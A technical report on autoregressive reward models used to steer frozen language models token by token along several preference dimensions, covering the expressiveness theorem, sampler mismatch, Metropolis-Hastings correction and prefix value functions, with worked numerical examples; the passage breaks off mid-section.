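# Autoregressive Reward Models Trained Separately for Each Preference Dimension

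## What an autoregressive reward model is and what it is used for

An autoregressive reward model (ARM) is a language model whose log-probability for a response serves as that response's reward. Developers train it on people's choices between whole responses. The log-probability is a sum with one term per token, so the reward splits into a separate reward for each token, and an ARM can therefore steer a second language model while that model generates text. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and also proposed training one ARM for each attribute that people care about, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and mixing them at the time of use.

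The main advantage of ARMs is lower cost. The usual way to make a language model more helpful or less harmful is to retrain it on human preferences. This is expensive for a large model and fixes one balance between the attributes, so a developer who wants a different balance has to train again. With ARMs, the large model (the "base model" from here on) stays frozen, and the developer can change the balance by changing a couple of numbers. The ARM can also be much smaller than the model it steers. Xu and colleagues used ARMs with 7 billion parameters to steer base models with 65 and 70 billion, an approach called weak-to-strong guidance.

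### Tokens, preference pairs and rewards

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The LLaMA models behind most of the GenARM experiments have about 32,000 of them. From a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. A sampling program draws one entry according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the response. The probability of a complete response y is therefore a product:

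$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} denotes all the response tokens before it. "Autoregressive" means that each token depends on the tokens before it.

The training data for a reward model are preference pairs. A labeler sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. To get from such marks to numerical rewards, most work in the field assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one response depends only on how far its reward exceeds the other's:

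$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is 1 point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these chances, so only the differences between their rewards matter. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response to prompt x and y_l is the other one. This loss is close to zero when the preferred response has a much higher reward, and it grows as the other response's reward rises above it.

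An ordinary reward model is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number for the complete response. It is called a trajectory-level reward model because "trajectory" is the reinforcement learning term for a whole sequence of steps.

### The ideal distribution, and why a generator cannot use it directly

Simply chasing the highest reward works badly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons: the model drifts towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, and its output collapses to a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore charges a price for leaving the base model:

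$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the steered model π produces. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the weight of this divergence relative to the reward, so a higher β keeps the steered model closer to the base model.

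This problem has an exact solution, the KL-regularized optimal policy ("policy" being the reinforcement-learning word for a distribution over what to do next):

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula multiplies the base model's probability for a response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to one. For example, if there were only two possible responses, with base probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the less likely one had a reward two points higher, its probability would rise to 45% at β = 1 and to 86% at β = 0.5.

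Reinforcement learning is used to approximate this distribution by changing the model's weights. An alternative that should take less compute is to leave the weights unchanged and sample from the right-hand side of the formula. Much of the work on steering frozen models starts from this formula. For example, *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) uses it to choose which style attributes to write into a user's prompt.

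The formula is hard to use because it applies to whole responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible 128-token responses has 577 digits, so computing Z(x) by summing over them is infeasible, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation. The sampling program also has to pick the first token before there is a response to score. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) formulates this problem with a reward of zero for every token except the one that ends the response.

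Two earlier methods tried to work around this with trajectory-level reward models. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) appends each of the most likely next tokens to the unfinished text and scores the fragment, although the reward model was trained only on complete responses. Chakraborty and colleagues use an already aligned language model to complete the response after each candidate token, then score the completions.

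The second method is slow. Xu and colleagues timed the generation of 128 tokens on one GPU. Transfer Q took about 131 seconds, even with its completions cut off after 20 tokens, while ARGS took 7.7 seconds and steering with an ARM took 7.3. At that setting, speed is a strong reason to prefer ARMs to Transfer Q but a negligible reason to prefer them to ARGS, so the case for ARMs over ARGS has to rest on the quality of the scores.

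### The reward as a sum over tokens

The ARM's answer to the missing token rewards is a choice of formula. Xu and colleagues define the reward of a response as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π_r is the next-token distribution of the ARM. Each term in the sum is a token reward. If the ARM gives the first token of a response a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.1, the token rewards are −0.69 and −2.30, and the total so far is −2.99. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so no response ever earns a reward above zero. That does no harm, since only differences between rewards matter.

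Xu and colleagues proved that for any trajectory-level reward, there is a log-probability reward with the same preferences and the same optimal policy, so requiring the reward to be a log-probability does not restrict either.

The developers train the ARM on ordinary preference pairs, without labels for individual tokens. A Bradley-Terry-style loss pushes the sum of token rewards for the preferred response above the sum for the rejected one, and the token rewards emerge as a by-product. Xu and colleagues give an example from an ARM that they trained on harmlessness comparisons. The prompt asks for an effective way to deal with people who disagree. In the harmless response, "respect" and "kind" get high token rewards, and in the harmful one, "ignore" and "cruel" get low ones. This is encouraging, but it is only one prompt and two short sentences. The probabilities at each position add up to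 one, so a token reward is always relative to the other tokens that could have appeared there.

The two kinds of reward model are built almost the same way. The ARM keeps the language model's usual last layer, with one output for every entry in the vocabulary, while the trajectory-level model has a single output. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the ARM had 6.74 billion parameters and took 12,162 seconds to train, while the trajectory-level model had 6.61 billion and took 11,722 seconds.

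That last layer makes the ARM practical for steering. One forward pass (one run of the network over the text so far) yields the token rewards of all 32,000 candidates at once, because a language model already produces a probability for every possible next token. A trajectory-level model returns one number per run, so ARGS needs a separate run for each candidate, and its main experiments considered only the ten most likely tokens.

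### Steering with one model

Putting the ARM's reward into the closed-form solution and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = -\log Z(x) + \sum_t \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Apart from Z(x), everything on the right is now a sum over tokens. This invites the rule that GenARM uses to draw the next one:

$$\tilde{\pi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \big(\pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)^{1/\beta}$$

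The sign ∝ means "proportional to". For each token in the vocabulary, the program multiplies the base model's probability by the ARM's probability raised to the power 1/β, then divides by the total so the results add up to one. At β = 1, the exponent has no effect. A larger β flattens the ARM's distribution until it barely affects the result, and a smaller β sharpens it.

The tilde is there because the closed-form solution and the practical procedure do not, in general, give the same distribution. The closed-form solution normalizes once, over complete responses (the whole-response target), while the practical procedure normalizes at every step (the token-by-token sampler).

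Before ARMs, Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) combined several language models in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* by taking a weighted sum of their next-token log-probabilities and normalizing the result at each token. The weights could be negative, to steer away from a style. GenARM adopts this sampling procedure and uses it with models whose training suits it.

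The ARM and the base model must share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because their distributions are multiplied entry by entry and each entry must stand for the same token in both. Entry 9,906 in the vocabulary of the open model OLMo2 is "Hello", but the same number may stand for something unrelated in another vocabulary. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* that simple arithmetic on next-token probabilities can be done directly only when the models have the same vocabulary.

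Renumbering the entries would not fix this, because tokenizers also split text in different places. Hayase and colleagues give the example of OLMo2-1B, which assigns " world" a probability of about 3% after "Hello". Its tokenizer would never split " world" into " wor" and "ld", so when the model receives "Hello" and " wor", it assigns "ld" a probability of only about 0.05%. An ARM that received text split in unfamiliar places could give similarly poor scores.

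They address this by converting each model's predictions from tokens to single bytes, which all models share. This let them steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with two small OLMo2 models, though generation was slower. It is usually easier to build a set of ARMs from a small model in the base model's own family, as Xu and colleagues did.

Within that limit, developers can attach the same ARM to base models of different sizes, such as 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, because training the ARM involves no base model. By contrast, direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs relative to a fixed reference model.

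### Steering with several models

Helpfulness and harmlessness are two preference dimensions, and they conflict whenever somebody asks for help with something harmful. The GenARM approach is to train a separate ARM for each dimension i on preference pairs with labels for that dimension alone. Whoever uses the system then supplies a preference vector α, with one weight α_i per dimension. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, define these weights as non-negative numbers that sum to one. The total reward is the weighted sum of the separate rewards, and the sampling rule becomes

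$$\tilde{\pi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \prod_i \big(\pi_r^{(i)}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)^{\alpha_i/\beta}$$

Setting a weight to zero removes that ARM from the product. The weights can differ between users without retraining any model.

With separate ARMs, generating each token takes one forward pass through the base model and another through each ARM. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) note in *UniARM* that k dimensions require training and running k reward models. Like Lin and colleagues, they propose a single jointly trained ARM instead. Separate ARMs are still used as a starting point. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) begin with one ARM per objective and a preference vector, then replace the weighted sum with the equilibrium of a game between the objectives. *Token-Level Inference-Time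 Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the single-model version to models that take images as input.

Xu and colleagues show the effect of mixing ARMs with three answers to a request for instructions on posting a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. The first answer, from a language model they fine-tuned with DPO on helpfulness data alone, begins "There are several ways" and recommends using the president's real profile photo and an online service for making such tweets. The second, from a DPO model trained on harmlessness data alone, begins "I would discourage", warns that such posts can break the platforms' terms of service, and offers no alternative. The third, from a base model steered by two ARMs with equal weights, begins "It is not advisable", mentions impersonation and legal trouble, and then suggests quoting the president's official account or running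 a parody account.

The opening words are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "There", "It" and "I", and β = 0.5. The first three columns below give invented probabilities, and the last three give the sampling rule's results for three preference vectors.

| First word | Base model | Helpfulness ARM | Harmlessness ARM | Helpfulness only | Equal weights | Harmlessness only |
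|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| It | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 9% | 47% | 35% |
| I | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1% | 26% | 64% |

With equal weights each α_i is 0.5, so both exponents are 1 and the rule simply multiplies the three probabilities. "It" scores 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.027, while the other two words score 0.015 each. None of the three models ranks "It" first, but it gets the highest score because a very low probability from any one model makes the product small, and "It" is moderately likely under both ARMs. After the program draws a word, all three models run again on the longer text, and their probabilities for the next token are combined in the same way. Presumably this had a similar effect later in the real answer, where a flat refusal would have had a low probability under the helpfulness ARM and instructions for forgery a low one under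 the harmlessness ARM.

The example is thin evidence. It is a single hand-picked prompt, and the two extreme answers come from fine-tuned models, so they do not show what the same two ARMs would have produced at weights of one and zero. The safety of the middle answer also depends on who labeled the harmlessness data. A parody account of the president is not so far from a fake one, so stricter labelers might have marked that suggestion down.

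## What the expressiveness theorem proves, and what token-by-token sampling loses

Xu and colleagues proved that requiring an ARM's reward to be a log-probability does not reduce its expressiveness in principle. Their proof is short and sound, but it applies to the target distribution over whole responses, whereas GenARM samples token by token. The same ARM can give noticeably different distributions under the two procedures, and the theorem offers no guarantee for token-by-token sampling, which is what developers use.

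### The theorem and its proof

Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

$$r_1(x,y) - r_2(x,y) = f(x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues had already shown that equivalent rewards, which differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt, give the same preference probabilities and the same KL-regularized optimal policy. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so f(x) cancels. In the formula for the optimal policy, adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the term for each response and the sum of those terms, Z(x), by exp(f(x)/β), so the probabilities stay the same.

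Equivalence sorts all possible rewards into classes. According to the theorem, each class contains exactly one reward of the form log π_r(y | x), where π_r is a probability distribution over complete responses. To find it, take any reward r in the class and define

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y)}{\sum_z \exp r(x,z)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible responses z to the prompt. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and the subtracted term is the same for every response, so log π_r is equivalent to r. For example, if a prompt had only two possible responses, with rewards of 0 and 2, the sum would be 1 + 7.39 = 8.39, and its logarithm 2.13. The new rewards would be −2.13 and −0.13, which are the logarithms of 12% and 88%.

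We still need to show that each class contains only one such reward. If log π_1 and log π_2 are equivalent, then π_2(y | x) = π_1(y | x) exp(f(x)). Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)), so π_1 and π_2 are the same distribution.

Xu and colleagues train with a loss in which the reward is the log-probability times a scale factor, β_r. Their theorem also holds for this reward, β_r log π_r, with any positive β_r. The proof is the same except that the formula divides r by β_r before taking the exponential. A smaller β_r gives a sharper distribution, which also affects how much one ARM counts relative to others. The calculations below use β_r = 1 unless otherwise stated.

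The theorem supplies probabilities for complete responses, and an ARM needs them for next tokens. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, proved that the two match one to one. Let S(x, y_{≤t}) be the sum of exp(reward) over all complete responses that begin with the tokens y_{≤t}. Then

$$\pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{S(x, y_{\le t})}{S(x, y_{<t})}$$

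Multiplying these ratios along a response cancels everything except the first denominator and the last numerator, which gives back π_r(y | x). Blondel and colleagues compute the sums by starting at the ends of the responses and working backward through every possible prefix. Nobody could do this with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so developers have to rely on training to approximate the result.

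Still, in the formula, an ideal token reward depends on the rewards of all the responses that could follow the token, with each response counted once, no matter how likely the base model is to write it. This equal counting causes the problem with token-by-token sampling.

### What has to hold for the theorem to apply

Xu and colleagues state the theorem for any reward, but the proof divides by the sum of exp(reward) over all responses, so this sum has to be finite. If responses can be arbitrarily long, there are infinitely many of them, and any reward with a lower bound makes the sum infinite. Blondel and colleagues avoid this by capping the length, so that the token that ends the response gets a probability of 1 at the last permitted position. Without a cap, each extra token multiplies the number of possible responses by about 32,000, so the reward would have to drop by more than 10.4 points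 per token (the natural logarithm of 32,000) to keep the sum finite. Real systems cap the length of responses anyway, so the finite-sum condition is easy to meet.

The network also has to be able to represent the distribution. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved that this can fail even when complete responses are easy to score. In their proof, a prompt contains a logical formula with many variables, and the response has to make the formula true by setting each variable to true or false. A trajectory-level reward model could check a complete answer quickly. But the ideal token reward for the first value depends on how many correct answers begin with that value, and even finding out whether there are any is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every large formula. Under a standard assumption in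 complexity theory, a next-token model can fit such distributions only if its number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text, no matter how much data and compute are used to train it.

Politeness or harmlessness probably doesn't pose problems of this kind, but the correctness of a proof or program might, because a mistake near the end can make the whole answer wrong even if it began well. Xu and colleagues left mathematics and coding to future work.

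Finally, training has to find the distribution. A preference dataset covers thousands of responses, but the number of possible responses has hundreds of digits, and the loss doesn't directly constrain the rest. Many distributions therefore fit the data equally well, and the starting point affects which one training reaches. In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues started from a language model already fine-tuned on preferred responses and trained it for one pass through the preference data. The resulting ARM presumably keeps many of that model's habits, and it may be far from the distribution in the theorem. The exact calculations that follow are about the theorem's ARM, which the ARMs in use only approximate.

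### An example with four responses

Suppose a response is a letter, A or B, followed by a digit, 0 or 1. The base model writes A or B with probability 0.5 each. After A, it writes 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. After B, it writes each digit with probability 0.5. With β = 1, the invented rewards in the table give the following distributions.

| Response | Base model | exp(reward) | Whole-response target | Theorem's ARM | Token-by-token sampler |
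|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.132 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| A1 | 0.05 | 9 | 0.132 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| B0 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.368 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.368 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the base probabilities by exp(reward) gives 0.45, 0.45, 1.25 and 1.25, and dividing these by their sum of 3.4 gives the target. The two responses that begin with A together get a probability of 0.265.

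The theorem's ARM divides exp(reward) by its sum, 20. Its probability for a first token of A is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, the same as for B. The base model also gives the two letters equal probability, so the token-by-token sampler picks A half the time, nearly twice as often as it should. The second token adds no further error. After A, the ARM's probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 cancel the base model's 0.9 and 0.1, so each digit has a probability of 0.5, as in the target.

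The error comes from the first token. The ARM's probability for A is proportional to the sum of exp(reward) over the continuations of A, which ignores how likely the base model is to write each one. The sums are 1 + 9 after A and 5 + 5 after B, so the ARM gives A and B equal probability. But the base model usually writes 0 after A and rarely produces the high-reward A1. The average of exp(reward) over the base model's own continuations is therefore 1.8 after A and 5 after B. A prefix value function for this base model would capture that difference.

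The sampler's output is worse than the target on both parts of the objective. Its average reward is 1.35, against 1.47 for the target, and its KL divergence from the base model is 0.255, against 0.250. Subtracting the divergence from the reward gives 1.10 for the sampler and 1.22 for the target. The unsteered base model scores 0.91, so the sampler achieves about 60% of the possible improvement. Steering with the ARM helps in this example, but less than a developer might expect from the theorem.

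Response length can go wrong for the same reason, and much more severely. Suppose every response has the same reward, so that the whole-response target is the base model itself. The theorem's ARM gives every complete response the same probability, and because long responses vastly outnumber short ones, it gives the end token a tiny probability. Suppose three positions are left before the cap, and the last is reserved for the end token. Ending immediately yields one response, while each of the 32,000 other tokens leaves 32,001 possible responses. If the base model gives the end token a probability of 99% here, the sampler gives it 0.3%. The effect is stronger earlier in the response, and the sampler would run almost every response up to the cap.

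An ARM that did this would be useless, but Xu and colleagues got good responses from theirs. Their ARMs probably avoided the problem because they began as language models that already ended responses at sensible points, and training on preference pairs mostly preserved this behavior. If so, GenARM works partly because its ARMs differ from those in the theorem.

### A different ARM would make the sampler exact

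For any base model that gives every response a positive probability, there is an ARM with which the token-by-token sampler produces the whole-response target exactly, so the mismatch is not a limit of the architecture. Xu and colleagues do not discuss this ARM, and the derivation below is original to this report.

Write π* for the KL-regularized optimal policy under the true reward. Like any distribution over responses, it has next-token probabilities. Define the ARM by

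$$\pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{c(x, y_{<t})} \left( \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right)^{\beta}$$

where c makes the probabilities add up to one. The sampler raises π_r to the power 1/β, which undoes the power of β, and multiplies by the base probability, which cancels the denominator. Only π* and a constant remain, and normalizing removes the constant.

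In the example, the optimal probabilities for the first token are 0.265 and 0.735. Dividing both by 0.5 and normalizing leaves them unchanged, so the ARM gives A a probability of 0.265. After A, the optimal probabilities are 0.5 each, and dividing them by 0.9 and 0.1 and normalizing gives 0.1 and 0.9. After B, both digits get 0.5. The sampler now writes A with the optimal probability of 0.265.

This ARM ranks complete responses wrongly. It gives A1 a probability of 0.9 × 0.265 = 0.238 and B0 a probability of 0.368, although A1 has the higher true reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer A1 to B0 in 9 out of 14 comparisons, or 64%, but this ARM implies 39%. Training on preference pairs would therefore push a model away from this ARM. With unlimited data and a perfect network, training would end at the theorem's ARM, the only one whose log-probabilities fit the preferences.

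Adjusting β_r does not help, since it stretches or compresses the rewards without changing their order. If the developer changes β_r in training and adjusts the sampler's exponent to keep the whole-response target the same, the probability that the sampler writes A is 56% at β_r = 0.5. It approaches 37.5% as β_r grows, which is still well above 26.5%.

The GenARM paper's abstract is right that an ARM can guide a frozen model towards any distribution that an ordinary reward model could achieve. But with token-by-token sampling, the ARM that does so is generally different from the one that the training loss favors. Its definition also includes the base model's probabilities, so it is specific to that model, and a developer who trained it could not reuse it with models of different sizes.

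### Correcting the sampler with its own normalizers

There is a way to keep the ordinary ARM and correct the responses afterwards. It uses the sum that the sampler divides by at each step, called the step's normalizer. For several ARMs, this is

$$z_t = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \prod_i \big(\pi_r^{(i)}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big)^{\alpha_i/\beta}$$

The whole-response target does not divide by these sums. Multiplying them back in therefore recovers it, apart from a constant:

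$$\text{target}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \tilde{\pi}(y \mid x)\, \rho(y), \qquad \rho(y) = \prod_t z_t$$

The sampler already computes every z_t, so finding the weight ρ of a finished response takes no extra model calls. In the example, the first normalizer is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The second is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after A and 0.5 after B. The weights are therefore 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 for responses that begin with A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for those that begin with B. The sampler produces both kinds equally often, so the corrected share of A is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25), or 26.5%.

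To use the weights, a program generates several complete responses and picks one. Importance resampling picks a response with probability proportional to its weight. The Metropolis-Hastings method goes through the responses in order, keeping one as the current choice. It switches to the next response if that response has a higher weight, and otherwise switches with probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the current one. The final choice is the output.

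Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) proved in *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* that, for any number of generated responses, the output distribution of Metropolis-Hastings is at least as close to the target as that of importance resampling. This holds for a broad family of distance measures, including the KL divergence in both directions. With two or more responses, Metropolis-Hastings is strictly closer in KL divergence unless the sampler was already exact.

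For the four-response example, the probabilities of an output that begins with A are as follows. The target is 26.5%.

| Responses generated | Importance resampling | Metropolis-Hastings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 33.9% | 28.9% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 27.2% |

The row for two responses shows why Metropolis-Hastings does better. A quarter of the time, both responses begin with A, so both methods must return one that does. When there is one of each, importance resampling picks A 26.5% of the time, which would be correct if the other cases did not already return A too often. Metropolis-Hastings always switches from A to B, but switches from B to A only 36% of the time (0.09 / 0.25). Since it is equally likely to start with either, it picks A 18% of the time, which offsets part of the excess.

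Kurennoy and colleagues studied products of trained policies, which are complete language models that each optimize one reward, rather than ARMs. Their comparison also applies to ARMs, because the proof requires only a finite set of responses and positive weights. They also show that when the policies are very similar, the sampler's error shrinks quickly with the remaining difference between them, and each extra Metropolis-Hastings response makes it shrink faster. This second result does not apply to ARMs, because it requires the exponents in the product to add up to one, as they do for the policies but not for a base model and its ARMs.

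A few details can break the correction. The program has to compute each z_t from normalized log-probabilities. The networks' raw outputs give the right sampler but the wrong weights, because they leave out each model's normalizing constant. Limiting the combined distribution to its most likely tokens, a common practice in text generation, removes responses that the target includes. Dividing log ρ by the length of the response generally changes the target.

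### Why long responses are hard to correct

Every candidate has to be a complete response, which takes a full run of the base model and all the ARMs. Generating the candidates in parallel reduces the added waiting time. On one Nvidia H200 GPU, Kurennoy and colleagues measured only 16–20% more waiting time with three candidates per prompt than with one candidate, although the number of generated tokens roughly tripled.

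Length is the more serious obstacle. Neither method can return a response that the sampler never produced, and small errors at individual tokens compound over a long text. Kurennoy and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the number of candidates must grow exponentially with length. This applies to every method that picks from independently generated responses, even when the target is fully known.

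Their result can be applied to a longer response made of many independent copies of the four-response example, one after another. Each copy adds 0.115 to the KL divergence of the sampler from the target. For 64 copies, or 128 tokens, the critical number of candidates is about e^7.4, or 1,600. For 256 tokens, it is about 2.5 million. Even with the critical number of candidates, the remaining error would be large. It tends to one half as the responses get longer, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

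An alternative is to make corrections during generation with sequential Monte Carlo, a general technique that *Power-SMC* (2026) describes. The program generates several responses in parallel and updates their weights after every token. When the weights become too uneven, it copies the unfinished responses with large weights, drops those with small ones and resets the weights. This keeps early errors from multiplying through the whole text.

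To do this well, the program would need to know how promising each unfinished response is, which depends on all its possible continuations. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) replaces this unknown quantity with an easily computed function of the unfinished text. Such a function can fail to distinguish good starts from bad ones. In the example, the normalizer at the first step is 0.5 whichever letter the sampler writes, so weights based on it don't reflect that A is the worse start, and the difference appears only after the second token.

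Kurennoy and colleagues compared Metropolis-Hastings with sequential Monte Carlo and another method on 23 small problems where they could measure the error. With the same amount of computation, Metropolis-Hastings had the lowest estimated error on 17 of them. But the responses in these problems had at most 10 tokens, so the result is little evidence about paragraphs, where sequential Monte Carlo should have its main advantage.

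### How much the correction matters in practice

Kurennoy and colleagues tested whether moving closer to the target makes responses better on a small Google model, Gemma-4-E2B-it. They trained one version for helpfulness and another for harmlessness with DPO, combined the two at three weightings, and used Metropolis-Hastings to choose among 17 responses per prompt. The outputs moved towards the target. The objective that the target maximizes improved by at least 0.28 at equal weights, and by at least 0.06 and 0.16 at the other two weightings.

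The scores from separate reward models were less encouraging. Harmlessness rose by 0.04 to 0.09 points, but helpfulness fell by 0.08 to 0.11. The weighted total fell at two of the three weightings and showed no clear change at the third. This is consistent with the theory, because the target balances reward against closeness to a reference model rather than maximizing reward alone. The correction also favors responses on which the two policies agree, and in this test those were apparently safer and less helpful. A developer who cares mainly about the reward scores would have generated 17 responses without any benefit.

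The Metropolis-Hastings correction helped more on grade-school math problems, with one policy trained for accuracy and one for brevity. Using it to choose among 17 responses raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and shortened the answers by 16 to 42 tokens. Three responses gave most of the accuracy gain. However, a majority vote among the same 17 answers was 1.2 to 1.6 points more accurate than the correction, so accuracy alone would be a poor reason to use it.

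Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, also found that reweighting responses by the product of the normalizers had little effect on reward. PoEM predicts what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce by combining policies already trained on other rewards. The experiment used policies trained from a 0.6-billion-parameter model to reward simple properties of text, such as formality or vocabulary diversity. They combined two, four or eight policies at two strengths each, and sampled 64 responses of up to 96 tokens for each of 16 prompts before reweighting.

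The sampler clearly differed from the whole-response target, and the gap grew with the number of policies, which is a concern for anyone who plans to combine many preference dimensions. At the standard strength, the KL divergence between them was 0.62 with two policies, 1.10 with four and 1.59 with eight. Yet reweighting changed the average reward by no more than 0.03 standard deviations in any of the six settings. Hamidieh and colleagues also trained a policy directly on each combined reward. The sampler was closer to this policy than the whole-response target was in all six settings, and the difference was statistically significant in five. They concluded that normalizing at every token is not what limits their method.

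This is good evidence that the gap doesn't always matter, but the rewards probably made the test easy. Formality and vocabulary diversity build up gradually over a text, so the first token rarely commits the sampler to a bad ending. In the four-response example, the error arises because a good response depends on a continuation that the base model seldom writes. Harmlessness may sometimes pose the same problem, for instance when a reply begins with an innocent explanation and ends with a dangerous instruction. The largest combination also left few samples to judge by, because at the higher strength the uneven weights reduced the 64 responses per prompt to the equivalent of about seven.

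*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that multiplies the probabilities one model gives to an answer after several separate attempts at reasoning. Correcting the token-by-token product with sequential Monte Carlo mostly changed the wording of the answers and had little effect on task performance, so the uncorrected sampler, which takes less compute, remained the main method.

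None of these experiments used ARMs, and the gap between the sampler and its target may be larger for ARMs than in the products that Kurennoy and colleagues and Hamidieh and colleagues studied. The exponents in those products add up to one, so if all the policies are identical, the product is just that policy, every normalizer is 1 and the sampler is exact. With ARMs, the base model has an exponent of 1 and the ARMs add another 1/β in total, so even an ARM identical to the base model produces a gap. In the four-response example, such an ARM would give a target that begins with A 62% of the time, while the sampler would stay at 50%. The reasoning experiment is closer to the ARM case, since each attempt has an exponent of 1.

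It is also unclear whether reweighting would improve the output of ARMs as developers train them. If an ARM has learned nothing and gives all 32,000 tokens the same probability at every step, it has no effect on sampling, and the result is the base model's distribution, which is sensible. The whole-response target at β = 1 instead divides the probability of a response by 32,000 for every extra token, so it strongly favors very short responses. A trained ARM is not that extreme, and preference pairs with responses of different lengths should counteract the effect. But if they counteract it only partly, normalizing at every step removes an unintended length penalty that reweighting would restore.

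Developers can check this for their own set of ARMs with an estimate from Kurennoy and colleagues that uses only the recorded weights. The estimate is the logarithm of the average weight across several responses to a prompt, minus the average of the logarithms of those weights. With more responses, it approaches the KL divergence of the target from the sampler. In the four-response example it approaches 0.125, which is the difference between the two objective scores before they are rounded to 1.10 and 1.22. A small number of responses gives an underestimate on average, so a value near zero is reassuring only if it stays there as the number grows. If the value is large, the next step is to compare the rewards and lengths of the responses before and after reweighting, since the correction is worth making only if it improves the responses.

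## How token rewards differ from prefix value functions

A prefix value function predicts, from an unfinished response, the reward that the finished one will get. Like an ARM, it can steer a frozen base model token by token, so a developer who wants adjustable helpfulness and harmlessness could train a separate model of either kind for each dimension. Developers train a prefix value function for one base model but train an ARM without one. Value functions can therefore be more accurate for that model, while ARMs take less compute to train and are easier to reuse.

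A developer who already has preference pairs for each attribute should usually start with ARMs. A value function is worth the extra work if the base model will stay the same and the reward depends heavily on how a response ends, or if the system has to detect a bad draft before finishing it.

### Predicting the final reward

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value of a prefix as the average final reward if the base model writes the rest:

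$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{>t} \sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here y_{>t} denotes the tokens after position t. The value of a complete response is simply its reward. To choose the next token, the program multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate by a factor that grows with the value of the text including that candidate:

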